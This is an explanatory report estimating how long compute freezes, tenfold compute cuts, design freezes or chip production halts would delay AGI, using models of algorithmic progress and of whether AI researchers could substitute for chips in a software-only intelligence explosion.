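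Respondents thought progress would suffer most if computing costs fell half as much, and least if researchers' effort or progress in algorithms were halved, but they thought all five factors mattered substantially. Grace and colleagues take this as evidence against the common view that cheap computing is the dominant cause of progress. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) supports that view with a simple economic model in which Moore's law, the long-running improvement in chips, is the main cause.

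The survey answers are weak evidence either way. More respondents than expected answered 0% or 100%, and Grace and colleagues suspect that some misunderstood the question. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues left this question out of the main results on AI progress when they published the survey in a journal in 2025.

The wording is also ambiguous. Suppose the price of an operation fell by 90%. Half of that fall could mean 45%, so that a dollar buys 1.8 times as many operations. It could also mean half as many halvings of the price, so that a dollar buys 3.2 times as many. The inputs also overlap, since cheaper computing lets researchers run more experiments, which may lead to better algorithms. Spending could still grow in this scenario, so it resembles a partial design freeze more than a compute freeze.

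### Finding an idea and benefiting from it

Researchers may need a lot of computing to find a better algorithm, or they may find it with little computing but need large training runs to get much benefit from it. The scaling experiments mostly concern the benefit and provide less evidence about how much computing it takes to find new ideas.

The transformer was useful at every scale Gundlach and colleagues tested. Even in tiny training runs, it needed only about an eighth of the LSTM's compute, a difference that a researcher with a few chips could notice. The new rule for dividing compute between model size and data was harder to discover because it made little difference in small runs. Some methods that help large models may even make small ones worse. Epoch AI also cites Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good at small scale but not at large scale.

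This search used about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Estimates for Chinese companies are similar.

Under a compute freeze, researchers could keep running about as many experiments each year as they do now, and could build on what they had already learned. But they couldn't keep increasing the number of experiments to make up for ideas becoming harder to find, and they couldn't test methods at scales far beyond the largest existing run. A compute cut would reduce the number or size of experiments, unless developers moved chips to research from other uses.

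Some known methods help more as training runs get larger, and their benefit would stop growing once the runs did. Runs might keep growing for some time after hardware progress stopped, because a developer could move chips from other uses to its biggest run.

During a freeze, researchers could also find methods that would become fully useful only after it ended. Forethought gives the example of an algorithm that makes training three times as efficient today but might make it 100 times as efficient in much larger runs. If developers suddenly got many more chips when the freeze ended, they could benefit from several years of these discoveries at once.

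## How long a delay do the models predict?

If a compute freeze leaves 22% of the growth in effective compute, progress that would have taken one year takes about four and a half. An AGI that was three years away would then be almost 14 years away. In general,

delay = time remaining × (1/s − 1)

where s is the share of the old rate of progress that survives.

This formula treats s as fixed, but a freeze probably wouldn't slow progress by the same amount every year. Algorithms might improve at nearly the old rate at first and slow down only as new ideas became harder to find. Models of AI progress estimate how the rate would change. The delays they predict from a compute freeze range from about one year to more than twelve, depending mostly on when the freeze starts and which milestone it delays.

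### How research becomes progress

Most of these models use an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research produces new ideas. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, write it for AI as:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the efficiency of the algorithms, dA/dt is the speed at which it rises, and E is experiment compute. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The exponent λ sets how much additional experiments help. If λ is 1, twice as much experiment compute gives twice as much progress, and if λ is 0.5, it gives only 1.4 times as much. The exponent β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find, which is easier to see after dividing both sides by A:

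growth rate of A ∝ E^λ / A^β

Each time the algorithms become twice as efficient, their growth rate falls by a factor of 2^β, unless more experiments make up for it. For the growth rate to stay constant, the top and bottom of the fraction must rise equally fast. That happens when:

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E

In the long run, algorithms can keep improving by the same percentage each year only if experiment compute also keeps growing by some fixed percentage a year.

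During a compute freeze, E stays constant. Algorithms still improve, but each further gain takes longer. Suppose their efficiency was tripling every year when the freeze began and β is 1. The first tripling after the freeze would take 1.8 years, the second 5.5 years, and the third about 16 years. With a higher β, the slowdown would come sooner.

### A rule for the length of tasks

Whitfill and colleagues combine this equation with METR's time horizon, which is how long humans take to do software tasks that an AI agent completes with a 50% success rate. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

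They assume that the time horizon, Y, depends only on effective compute, which is A multiplied by training compute, C. If a given percentage increase in effective compute always lengthens the time horizon by the same percentage, then:

growth rate of Y = γ × (growth rate of C + growth rate of A)

The number γ measures how strongly the time horizon responds to effective compute. The ideas equation supplies the growth rate of A. If training compute and experiment compute both grow at the same rate, g, the result is:

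growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g

The factors multiplying g are constant, so the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to the growth rate of computing. If the growth rate of computing halves, the growth rate of the time horizon halves too.

The argument that γ is constant rests on OpenAI's record from 2018 to 2025, when its research computing and its models' time horizons both grew at steady rates. Under the equations, both can grow steadily only if γ doesn't change. Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at 0.454, which means that ten times the training compute, with the same algorithms, lengthens the time horizon 2.8-fold. They cite a separate estimate by Ho and Whitfill that puts λ/β at about 0.95 for OpenAI. Together these figures imply that the time horizon should grow 0.89 times as fast as computing, which is fairly close to OpenAI's record, where the two have grown at almost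 the same rate.

### Testing the rule on two model families

If γ is constant, models built with the same algorithms should fall on a straight line when their time horizon is plotted against training compute on logarithmic scales. Models built with different algorithms should fall on parallel lines. To check this, Whitfill and colleagues used Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, two families of language models that come in several sizes. They measured the Llama models directly on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does. For most of the 30 data points, they inferred the time horizon from scores on other benchmarks.

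A single slope for all the models explained 90.6% of the variation that remained after allowing each combination of model family and benchmark its own starting level. The lines flattened slightly at the top, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, which left the largest models with too little data for their size. When Whitfill and colleagues replaced each model's training compute with the least compute that could have reached the same prediction error, the single slope explained 94.9%. They don't consider the result decisive, because it covers only two families and some of the flattening remained.

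The test also covers only part of the argument. It shows how a model's time horizon responds to training compute when the algorithms stay the same. It doesn't measure how much experiment compute researchers need to improve the algorithms, which is more disputed. The historical record doesn't settle that question either, because computing, research staff and spending all grew quickly over the same years, and any of them could have been the main cause of the improvement.

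The same data give a rough estimate of algorithmic progress. This is the growth in effective compute needed to explain the longer time horizons, minus the growth in training compute. It comes to about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% confidence interval from about twofold to 37-fold. The central estimate is fairly close to the 2.7-fold figure for predicting text, but the interval is too wide to rule out most of the other estimates.

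### Delays from a slowdown in spending

Whitfill and colleagues model a slowdown that comes from OpenAI's own plans, with no government intervention. The company's projected spending on computing follows its past trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly. They assume that chips continue to improve, with the number of operations a dollar buys growing at its 2018–2025 rate. Epoch AI's *compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that a slowdown could also happen because investors prefer to raise spending in steps and check the returns each time.

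On this path, AI agents reach a 50% success rate in 2033 on tasks that take a person one month. They would reach it in 2029 if computing kept to its trend. The delay for an 80% success rate on the same tasks is seven years.

Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them takes place after the slowdown. Suppose that the rate of progress halves at the start of 2028. A milestone due at the start of 2029 arrives a year late, because its last year of progress takes two, and one due at the start of 2032 arrives four years late. The time horizon for 80% success is always shorter than the one for 50%, so it has further to go to reach a given length when the slowdown starts.

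The delays would be longer still if the flattening in the Llama and Qwen results is real. In a version of the model where extra computing power helps less and less, the one-week milestone at 50% reliability is delayed by seven years instead of two. This version fits the data slightly better, explaining 97.2% of the variation, but it has an extra adjustable parameter. Thirty data points can't show whether the flattening will continue in much larger models.

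### What the rule implies for a freeze

The rule gives a growth rate of zero under a compute freeze. This is too pessimistic for the first years, because the rule describes the long run, after algorithmic progress has adjusted to the new growth rate of computing. Under the ideas equation, progress can continue after the freeze, but more and more slowly.

The rule also leaves out researchers' labour, which Whitfill and colleagues add to the equation in an appendix. They give labour about two-thirds of the weight in research and experiment compute the other third. Even then, halving the growth of computing reduces the growth of the time horizon by about 45%, compared with 50% in the simpler version. Labour makes so little difference because OpenAI's staff has grown only 1.6-fold a year, much more slowly than its computing. Since the effect is linear, ending the growth of computing would remove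 about 90% of the growth in the time horizon, and doublings that used to take seven months would eventually take almost six years.

All of this assumes that AI itself cannot take over as the main source of progress. In a software-only intelligence explosion, AI improves AI software faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. The basic version of the model excludes this possibility, because only experiment compute improves algorithms and any amount of additional labour, human or artificial, makes no difference. Whitfill and colleagues say plainly that this assumption is contestable, and that their forecasts hold only until such an explosion begins. There is no good estimate of how well AI labour can replace experiments, according to Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*

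### A freeze in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's model does allow AI to speed up research. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) divides progress into three stages. In the first, AI takes over programming, until an Automated Coder can replace a company's entire coding staff. In the second, AI develops research taste, the ability to choose good research directions and learn from experiments, until it becomes a Superhuman AI Researcher. In the third, AI improves itself, possibly as far as artificial superintelligence (ASI), defined as AI that, at virtually all cognitive tasks, exceeds the best humans by twice as much as they exceed the median professional.

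The model uses a form of the ideas equation in which research effort depends on experiment compute, human labour and AI labour. The first version set the effective compute an Automated Coder needs by extending the trend in METR's time horizon. The model's creators warn that only some of the inputs are based on data and the rest are intuitive guesses.

In early 2026, runs with project lead Daniel Kokotajlo's settings compared two dates for freezing both experiment and training compute. Without a freeze, the model predicted an Automated Coder in 2030 and superintelligence 1.33 years later.

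| Start of freeze | Automated Coder | From Automated Coder to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| No freeze | 2030 | 1.33 years |
| January 2029 | March 2031 | 4 years |
| January 2027 | 2039 | Well over 5 years |

Freezing hardware progress in 2027 delays the Automated Coder by about nine years and superintelligence by more than 12. Freezing it in 2029 delays the Automated Coder by only one year and superintelligence by almost four. AGI would probably arrive between the two, because an Automated Coder might lack many abilities outside software, while superintelligence goes far beyond a skilled person's level. A 2029 freeze would therefore delay AGI by roughly one to four years in this model.

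### Why the date matters so much

Part of the explanation is that computing power keeps growing until the freeze begins. Experiment compute was growing about threefold a year when these runs were made, and in the model, growth slows to about twofold a year by 2030. Two more years of growth would leave developers with six to nine times as much experiment compute when the freeze began. They would also have better algorithms and be much closer to the milestone.

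The other reason is that a freeze slows software progress gradually. Researchers keep the chips they have and lose only the additional chips they would have received later. This loss grows each year.

A simplified calculation shows how the effect builds up. The model assumes that ten times as much experiment compute makes research about 2.5 times as productive. With compute growing two- to threefold a year, that raises research effort by roughly 40% annually. Growth in human labour adds about 15%. On a logarithmic scale, growth in experiment compute therefore supplies about 70% of the growth in research effort:

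ln 1.40 ÷ (ln 1.40 + ln 1.15) = 0.336 ÷ 0.476 ≈ 0.71

After a hardware freeze, software progress eventually falls to 30% of its former rate, but the decline takes many years. If software had been improving at a steady rate before the freeze, the ideas equation implies that progress would average about 78% of that rate over the first two years and 49% over the first twelve.

The freeze also stops the growth of training compute, which supplies about half of total progress. Over twelve years, then, progress averages roughly a quarter of its old rate. This is close to the 22% from the scaling experiments and matches the full model's result for a 2027 freeze, where the Automated Coder takes twelve years from the start of the freeze instead of three. Over the first two years, progress averages about 39% of its old rate. The full model gives a somewhat smaller slowdown for a 2029 freeze, 2.2 years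 instead of 1.2. One likely reason is that the growth of computing in the model has already slowed by then, so the freeze removes less of it.

The calculation ignores the growing amount of research that AI does. This AI labour would partly make up for the missing chips, but the more of it a company had, the more its progress would depend on compute for experiments.

### The forecasts have since shortened

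These runs used a default date that the AI Futures Project no longer believes. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August it had moved to November 2027, as Lifland and colleagues reported. Brendan Halstead's August median was January 2029 and Eli Lifland's was January 2030. The November forecasts are earlier still, with even a Superhuman AI Researcher probably arriving in 2027.

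If an Automated Coder is due in late 2027, a freeze at the start of that year would come about as close to the milestone as the 2029 freeze did in the earlier runs, so the delay would be nearer one year than nine. This is only an analogy, since the starting level of computing and the speed of progress would both be different. But it shows that estimates of the delay can quickly go out of date, because the same model with the same freeze date may predict a delay of most of a decade under one set of forecasts and a year under another.

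The reason for the latest change also raises doubts about the model. Lifland and colleagues infer from METR's report that AI has progressed at about 1.7 times its historical rate. Even in Kokotajlo's August version, the most aggressive of the three, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance. Lifland and colleagues looked for the mistake but reached no firm conclusion. If the model underestimated how much AI labour can contribute, it may also have overestimated how much a freeze would slow research.

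### What if computing fell tenfold?

Cutting compute slows progress immediately. Researchers estimated the size of this effect with a version of the AI Futures Model, comparing two developers that reach the same level of ability. One keeps all its research and development computing but gets no more, while the other loses 90% of it and stays at that lower level. The median estimate is that progress is about six times slower after the cut, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to eight times.

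If an advance would take one year with the stock of chips frozen at its full level, it would take six years after the cut. The cut therefore adds five years compared with the freeze, and the total delay compared with continued growth would be longer.

This estimate assumes that the developer cuts compute by the same percentage for experiments, for running AI researchers, and for the final training of new models, but keeps its existing models. The last assumption causes a problem for forecasting models that multiply all the training compute a developer has used by the efficiency of its current algorithms. Cutting that total tenfold would imply that the developer had lost models it had already trained, while leaving it unchanged would imply that each new algorithm improved training runs that finished years ago.

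The solution is to apply new algorithms only to new training. Let Q be the effective compute already in the developer's best model, T the training operations it performs each year, and A the current efficiency of its algorithms. Then:

dQ/dt = T × A

so the growth rate of Q is T × A / Q. When T falls tenfold, progress also becomes ten times slower at once. It then recovers somewhat, because better algorithms raise A while Q hardly changes. Eventually Q grows at the same rate as A, and progress settles at a new speed. In August, Lifland and colleagues also changed the AI Futures Model so that software improvements need training to take effect, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely.

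### Deriving the sixfold slowdown

If the eventual slowdown is a factor of N, a developer with a tenth of the training compute each year takes N times as long and does N/10 times as much training in total. To reach the same ability, it needs algorithms 10/N times as efficient. If N is 6, for example, it does 60% as much training and needs algorithms about 1.67 times as efficient.

Research is slower for two reasons. The developer has less research effort, by a factor of f, because it can run fewer experiments. And it has to search for improvements beyond those the better-equipped developer needs, which the ideas equation makes harder by a factor of (10/N)^β. Together these give:

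N = f × (10/N)^β

Collecting the N terms on one side gives:

N = (f × 10^β)^(1/(1+β))

If β is close to zero, ideas barely get harder to find and N is close to f. Better algorithms then make up for the lost training compute, and only the loss of research effort matters. If β is very large, N approaches 10, because further algorithmic progress is almost impossible and the developer has to do the same amount of training with a tenth of the chips.

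If f is 2.5, the figure for the effect of experiment compute on research today, and β is 1.7, the formula gives a slowdown of 5.98. An f of 5 and a β of 0.36 also give about six. The higher f may be more realistic late in development, when AI supplies plenty of labour and experiments become the main constraint. Because both combinations give about the same slowdown, we can't tell from the sixfold estimate how much of the delay comes from lost experiments and how much from lost training.

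The formula assumes that progress has settled at its new speed. The simulations don't need that assumption, and with median settings they show progress slowing by a factor of 5.2 to about 6, depending on how capable AI is when the cut happens. If the cut comes two years before an Automated Coder, the median falls to about 5. The formula also gives 5 when f is 2.5 and β is 1, since the square root of 25 is 5.

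Most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how fast software is improving now. If algorithms are improving very quickly for the amount of research going into them, the difficulty of finding new ideas must be rising slowly, so β is low and the slowdown is smaller.

A real tenfold cut could slow progress by more than the estimate, because the model treats training as one continuous run. If a new design required training from scratch, developers would have to rebuild everything in Q at a tenth of the old speed. But developers could offset part of the cut by moving chips from inference to research. OpenAI split its computing evenly between the two in 2025. If it lost 90% of its total and used the rest only for research, its research computing would fall only fivefold. With f adjusted to match and β still at 1.7, the slowdown would be about 3.5-fold.

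As with a freeze, the delay depends on when the cut comes. An informal calculation with similar software equations combined a 90% cut in the leading laboratory's computing with an attack on the AI supply chain. The estimated delay to superintelligence was about 7.5 years, but it shrank towards six months as the cut came closer to the end of the training run that would have produced superintelligence.

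### Design freezes and production halts

None of these estimates models a design freeze or a production halt directly, but they suggest how each would differ from a compute freeze.

In the earlier example of a design freeze, about 76% of the growth in training compute remains. If the same is true of experiment compute, the rule from Whitfill and colleagues implies that the time horizon grows 76% as fast as before. A milestone three years away would then arrive about 11 months late. This delay is modest even though progress in the model depends entirely on compute.

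After a production halt, a leading developer whose research computing would normally have tripled in a year might still triple it once more by buying or renting chips from other users. The halt would then affect that developer roughly like a compute freeze that began a year later. In the AI Futures Model runs, starting a freeze two years later shortened the delay from nine years to one. A halt in chip production could therefore delay AGI much less than a freeze on each developer's computing, even if both began on the same day.

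### Which inputs come from asking researchers?

The assumption that ten times the experiment compute makes research 2.5 times as productive comes from interviewing and polling AI researchers. It strongly affects the estimates for both a freeze and a cut. With β at 1, progress after a tenfold cut would be 3.9 times slower if f were 1.5 and 7.1 times slower if f were 5. Researchers may find this effect hard to estimate, since few of them have had to continue a project after losing 90% of their chips.

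The predicted date of an Automated Coder also depends partly on surveys. In August, Lifland and colleagues began using coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, to help set the effective compute that an Automated Coder needs. In an April survey, Anthropic employees estimated their own uplift at about 4. METR measured only 1.04 to 1.2 in a study, but thought those figures were too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Kokotajlo chose a median of 2. This choice also affects the predicted delay, because a later date leaves more time for a freeze to take effect.

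Whitfill and colleagues base their model on measured time horizons, OpenAI's tax filings and the company's spending forecasts, rather than on such polls. But they had to partly guess which chips OpenAI bought and how fully it used them.

| Intervention | Model | Date of the stop | Delay | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower growth in computing | Whitfill and colleagues | About 2028 | One-month tasks: 4 years at 50% reliability, 7 years at 80% | Only experiment compute improves algorithms |
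| Slower growth in computing | Whitfill and colleagues, with diminishing returns | About 2028 | One-week tasks at 50% reliability: 7 years | Extra training compute helps less and less |
| Compute freeze | AI Futures Model | January 2027 | Automated Coder: about 9 years; superintelligence: more than 12 | Without a freeze, an Automated Coder arrives in 2030 |
| Compute freeze | AI Futures Model | January 2029 | Automated Coder: about 1 year; superintelligence: almost 4 | Without a freeze, an Automated Coder arrives in 2030 |
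| Tenfold compute cut, then a freeze | AI Futures Model, with training modelled as a continuous run | When AI reaches a chosen level of ability | Progress 6 times slower than under a freeze at the full level (80% interval: 3.5 to 8) | Developers cut all research and development uses equally |

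## Could AI researchers make up for missing chips?

A compute freeze fixes the number of chips, but not how much work each chip can do. Suppose a developer's chips can run 10,000 AI researchers, who then find a way to run the same model with half the computing power. The same chips can now run 20,000. If the larger team finds the next halving sooner than the smaller team found the last one, research gets faster and faster without any new chips. This process would be a software-only intelligence explosion, and it is the main way a compute freeze could fail.

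The loop breaks down if ideas get harder to find so quickly that the next halving takes 20,000 researchers longer than the last one took 10,000. It could also break down because research needs experiments, and all 20,000 researchers would have to share the same chips to run them.

### Cooks and ovens

In economics, the elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage by which a producer changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. Suppose a restaurant hires cooks and rents ovens, and wages double relative to the rent of an oven. If the elasticity is 2, the restaurant will use four times as many ovens per cook. If it is 1, the restaurant will use twice as many. If it is zero, the ratio won't change, because every cook needs one oven and has no use for a second.

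The elasticity also determines what happens if the restaurant can't get more ovens but can hire any number of cooks. Suppose ten cooks with ten ovens make 100 meals an evening, and cooks and ovens start out equally important.

| Elasticity | Meals with 100 cooks | Meals with 1,000 cooks | Meals with unlimited cooks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 182 | 198 | 200 |
| 1 | 316 | 1,000 | No limit |
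| 2 | 433 | 3,025 | No limit |

If the elasticity of substitution is below 1, cooks and ovens are complements, and the number of ovens limits the number of meals however many cooks there are. If it is above 1, they are substitutes, perhaps because extra cooks can make salads, which don't need ovens. In AI research, the ovens are the chips that run experiments, and the cooks are researchers, human or artificial.

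### When does the loop sustain itself?

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put this elasticity into the ideas equation. They assume that an AI can already do everything a human researcher does, so the total research labour is:

L = H + (A × K / c)

H is the number of human researchers, A is the efficiency of the algorithms, K is the inference compute, and c is the effective compute needed to run one AI researcher. As A rises and everything else stays fixed, the same chips supply more labour. Whether progress then becomes explosive depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find (β), how much extra research effort helps (λ), and labour's weight in research (w).

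| Elasticity between computing and labour | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | β < 0 |
| Exactly 1 | w × λ > β |
| Above 1 | λ > β |

If the elasticity of substitution is below 1, a fixed number of experiments caps research effort. Ideas keep getting harder to find while effort stops growing, so progress slows. This can be avoided only if β is negative, which means that ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve. In that case, a fixed team of humans could cause an intelligence explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

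If the elasticity is above 1, there is no limit to how much extra labour can speed up research. The loop sustains itself if the extra labour from better algorithms speeds up research more than the growing difficulty of finding new ideas slows it down. At exactly 1, there is still no limit, but extra labour helps less. If λ is 1, β is 0.8 and labour has two-thirds of the weight, an explosion happens with an elasticity above 1 but not at exactly 1.

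None of these conditions includes the number of chips. If the loop can sustain itself, having fewer chips slows it but doesn't stop it.

AI researchers could still speed up progress if the elasticity is below 1. If computing and labour start out equally important, research effort can rise to at most twice its starting level at an elasticity of 0.5, about three times at 0.61, and 512 times at 0.9. In the earlier example of a freeze with β at 1, the first three triplings of efficiency took 1.8, 5.5 and 16 years. With three times the research effort, they would take 0.6, 1.8 and 5.5 years. AI labour could therefore shorten the delay from a freeze considerably without causing an explosion.

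### Two estimates that disagree

To estimate the elasticity, Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, which gave them 27 firm-years (one firm in one year). If laboratories keep their costs down, the elasticity should show up in how they respond to prices:

ln(research compute ÷ staff) = σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + constant

Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers over the period, and laboratories used far more of it per employee. The estimated elasticity of substitution between computing and labour, σ, is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, so the two look like strong substitutes.

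But this version assumes that a given amount of computing is as useful for research today as it was in 2014. If researchers have to test ideas at close to the size of the largest models, each experiment needs more computing every year. Whitfill and Wu tried a second version, which replaces the amount of research compute with the number of frontier-scale experiments it allows. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

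An example with invented numbers shows why the answer reverses. Suppose that the price of computing falls to a tenth, wages double, the largest training run grows a hundredfold, and laboratories spend a growing share of their budgets on computing. Relative to wages, a unit of computing now costs a twentieth as much, but a frontier-scale experiment costs five times as much. If laboratories want raw computing, they have bought much more of something that became cheaper, as they would if it could replace researchers. If they want large experiments, they have spent more on something that became more expensive when they could have hired more people, which suggests that people can't replace the experiments.

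### How weak are the data?

The most serious weakness is the figure for research compute. Whitfill and Wu relied on a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every firm in every year. The ratio conflicts with the estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing that year went to experiments. A wrong ratio would not matter if the true one had stayed constant, but it may well have changed as laboratories grew.

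The assumption weakens the second version most, because it fixes the number of frontier-scale experiments in advance. It also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, which helps explain why that version appears to account for 98% of the variation.

Staff numbers include people who do no research. Reliable wages come only from the accounts of DeepMind and, for its first three years, OpenAI. The rest come from sources such as job advertisements and salary websites. The results also change with the sample and the method:

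| Sample or method | Elasticity, raw computing | Elasticity, frontier-scale experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 firm-years | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different measure of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu call these results qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is on the other side of the threshold that determines whether an explosion is plausible. If computing and labour started out equally important, a value of 0.89 would still allow research effort to grow more than 300-fold before reaching its ceiling. The data are therefore compatible with an explosion, a long burst of rapid progress, or almost no benefit from extra AI labour.

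### Can better researchers manage with fewer experiments?

Tom Davidson of Forethought thinks that a shortage of computing probably wouldn't prevent a software-only explosion, at least in its early stages. He argues that training runs have grown faster than laboratories' total computing, so laboratories can run fewer frontier-scale experiments than before, yet algorithms have kept improving. He also doubts that elasticities estimated from ordinary industries, where the mix of labour and capital changes modestly, apply to a laboratory that suddenly has a million times as much labour. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, puts the chance that such an explosion is feasible at roughly 50%.

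Better researchers could also choose experiments more carefully and learn more from small ones. Whitfill and Wu's second version includes a factor for this. If a test at a thousandth of full size predicts the full-size result, a laboratory can run a thousand times as many useful tests with the same chips. They treat the factor as fixed, but it would rise if AI researchers became better than people at predicting full-size results from small tests. Some evidence suggests that AI is getting better at research decisions. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison by Anthropic in which its Mythos Preview model made better choices than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models.

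Ege Erdil, an AI researcher formerly at Epoch AI, expects computing to be a tighter limit. He and his colleagues built GATE, an economic model of automation that uses an elasticity of 0.61 between different tasks. If that figure also applied to experiments and labour, unlimited AI researchers could only triple research effort. In a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

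Many ideas that look good in small tests fail in large ones, so a thousand more proposals from AI researchers might only lengthen the queue for chips. AI researchers also need chips to run. OpenAI has said that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents grew a hundredfold in six months. When total compute is growing, a laboratory can run more agents and more experiments at the same time, but during a freeze it has to cut one to expand the other.

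Extra AI labour may also run into limits before experiments become scarce. METR tested how much agents could speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their gains roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Human contributors kept finding improvements at about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. NanoGPT is already heavily optimised, so this result may understate what agents could do in less explored areas, but it shows that running an agent for longer isn't the same as having a better researcher.

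### How strong is the loop now?

Cunningham and colleagues ask how much each gain in AI capability raises research productivity, which lets them avoid choosing an elasticity. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts the results of many benchmarks on one scale. By their figures, doubling the efficiency of algorithms raises a model's score by about 4.5 points, and each further doubling takes about twice the research effort. The loop therefore sustains itself if 4.5 points are enough to double research productivity, a gain of about 15% per point.

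Anthropic's models gained 16 points from February 2025, when the company released its coding agent, to Claude Opus 4.8. If AI made Anthropic's staff four times as productive over that period, as staff estimated in April, each point raised their productivity by about 9%, and 4.5 points would raise it only about 1.5-fold. For 4.5 points to reach the threshold, AI would need to have made staff about nine times as productive over the same period. Cunningham and colleagues think even fourfold is very likely an overestimate, though they also think the gain per point is rising.

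The threshold is itself uncertain, because it assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. Epoch AI's best guess is tenfold. If that is right, and research inputs grew no faster than assumed, the threshold falls to about 7%, below the reported 9%. But researchers achieved their past gains while getting more chips. If experiments became scarce during a freeze, each capability point would add less to research productivity.

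Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI reaches a similarly uncertain answer in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, where AI progress has to meet two conditions. AI must become able to do a growing share of research tasks, because otherwise the tasks left to humans limit overall progress. The computing power it needs to run must also fall, because a fixed stock of chips has to cover more and more tasks.

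To estimate the first rate, he combines the growth of METR's time horizon with data on how long tasks take. On his central figures, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work, which is comfortably fast enough for an explosion. Efficiency is much closer to the minimum, since each doubling of cumulative research input makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient to run, and an explosion requires at least a factor of two.

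When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from ranges that covered the published evidence, both tests succeeded in 49% of cases. He warns that this figure is not the probability of an explosion. The share was zero among the fifth of cases with the slowest efficiency gains and 85% among the fifth with the fastest. His model also leaves out the compute needed for experiments, so it shows whether AI labour could grow fast enough, but not whether there would be enough chips to run those experiments.

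### What have the laboratories measured?

By October 2026, AI agents at OpenAI were doing 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher per day, 11 times as much as in May, according to Infobae. If labour could easily replace computing, such an increase should eventually speed up progress a great deal.

So far, the measured speed-up is small. The iXBT article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that, on OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI's own figure is 14 points a year since late 2024, so progress at OpenAI looks about 17% faster. But most of the increase in agent work came after May, and its effects may not have reached finished models yet. Much of the work is also routine. Agents succeed at answering technical questions 72% of the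 time, but at building environments for training and testing models only 29% of the time.

OpenAI also asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. OpenAI reported in November that the median answers were 30% of their team's computing or, in a separate question, 40% of its people. If those answers are right, today's agents could make up for losing almost a third of a team's chips, but the world's stock of chips grows by as much in under five months. The answers are also hypothetical, and are weak evidence of whether agents could make up for a much larger loss.

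Other evidence fits OpenAI's warning that computing may increasingly limit its experiments. OpenAI reported that in August, new security rules cut the computing used for experiments on its Astra models by 59% in a week. Researchers quickly found other uses for about 85% of the freed chips. If people had been the main constraint, more of those chips would probably have stood idle. The number of experiments per OpenAI researcher reached a record in August, but researchers also had more chips, so it's unclear how much of the increase came from agents.

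Google DeepMind's October report on its Gemini 4 Argon model found no significant overall acceleration in AI research. AI was writing more than three-quarters of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed human input. According to *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), the assessment relied on a survey of 12 senior managers and specialists. An internal index based on 92 tests had risen about 30% faster since April, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more investment and computing, not to AI speeding up research.

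Koray Kavukcuoglu, who became head of Google DeepMind in August, gave a different account six weeks later. Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026) reports that he credited recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to develop its successors, for faster development and better performance. Google had released more models since Argon, so both accounts could be true. But he gave no measurement of the effect, and Google's computing was also growing. *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Mathur, 2026) notes that Google's parent company expects to spend about $205 billion in 2026 on AI infrastructure and related projects.

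None of these laboratories has increased AI labour while holding computing fixed, as would happen under a compute freeze. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and computing, though they admit this would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both.

### When would a freeze have to begin?

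If experiments are the main constraint on AI progress, a compute freeze would delay AGI even after AI had taken over all the labour of AI research, because a million additional AI researchers would be competing for the same chips. A later freeze would cause a shorter delay, mainly because AGI would be closer when the freeze began.

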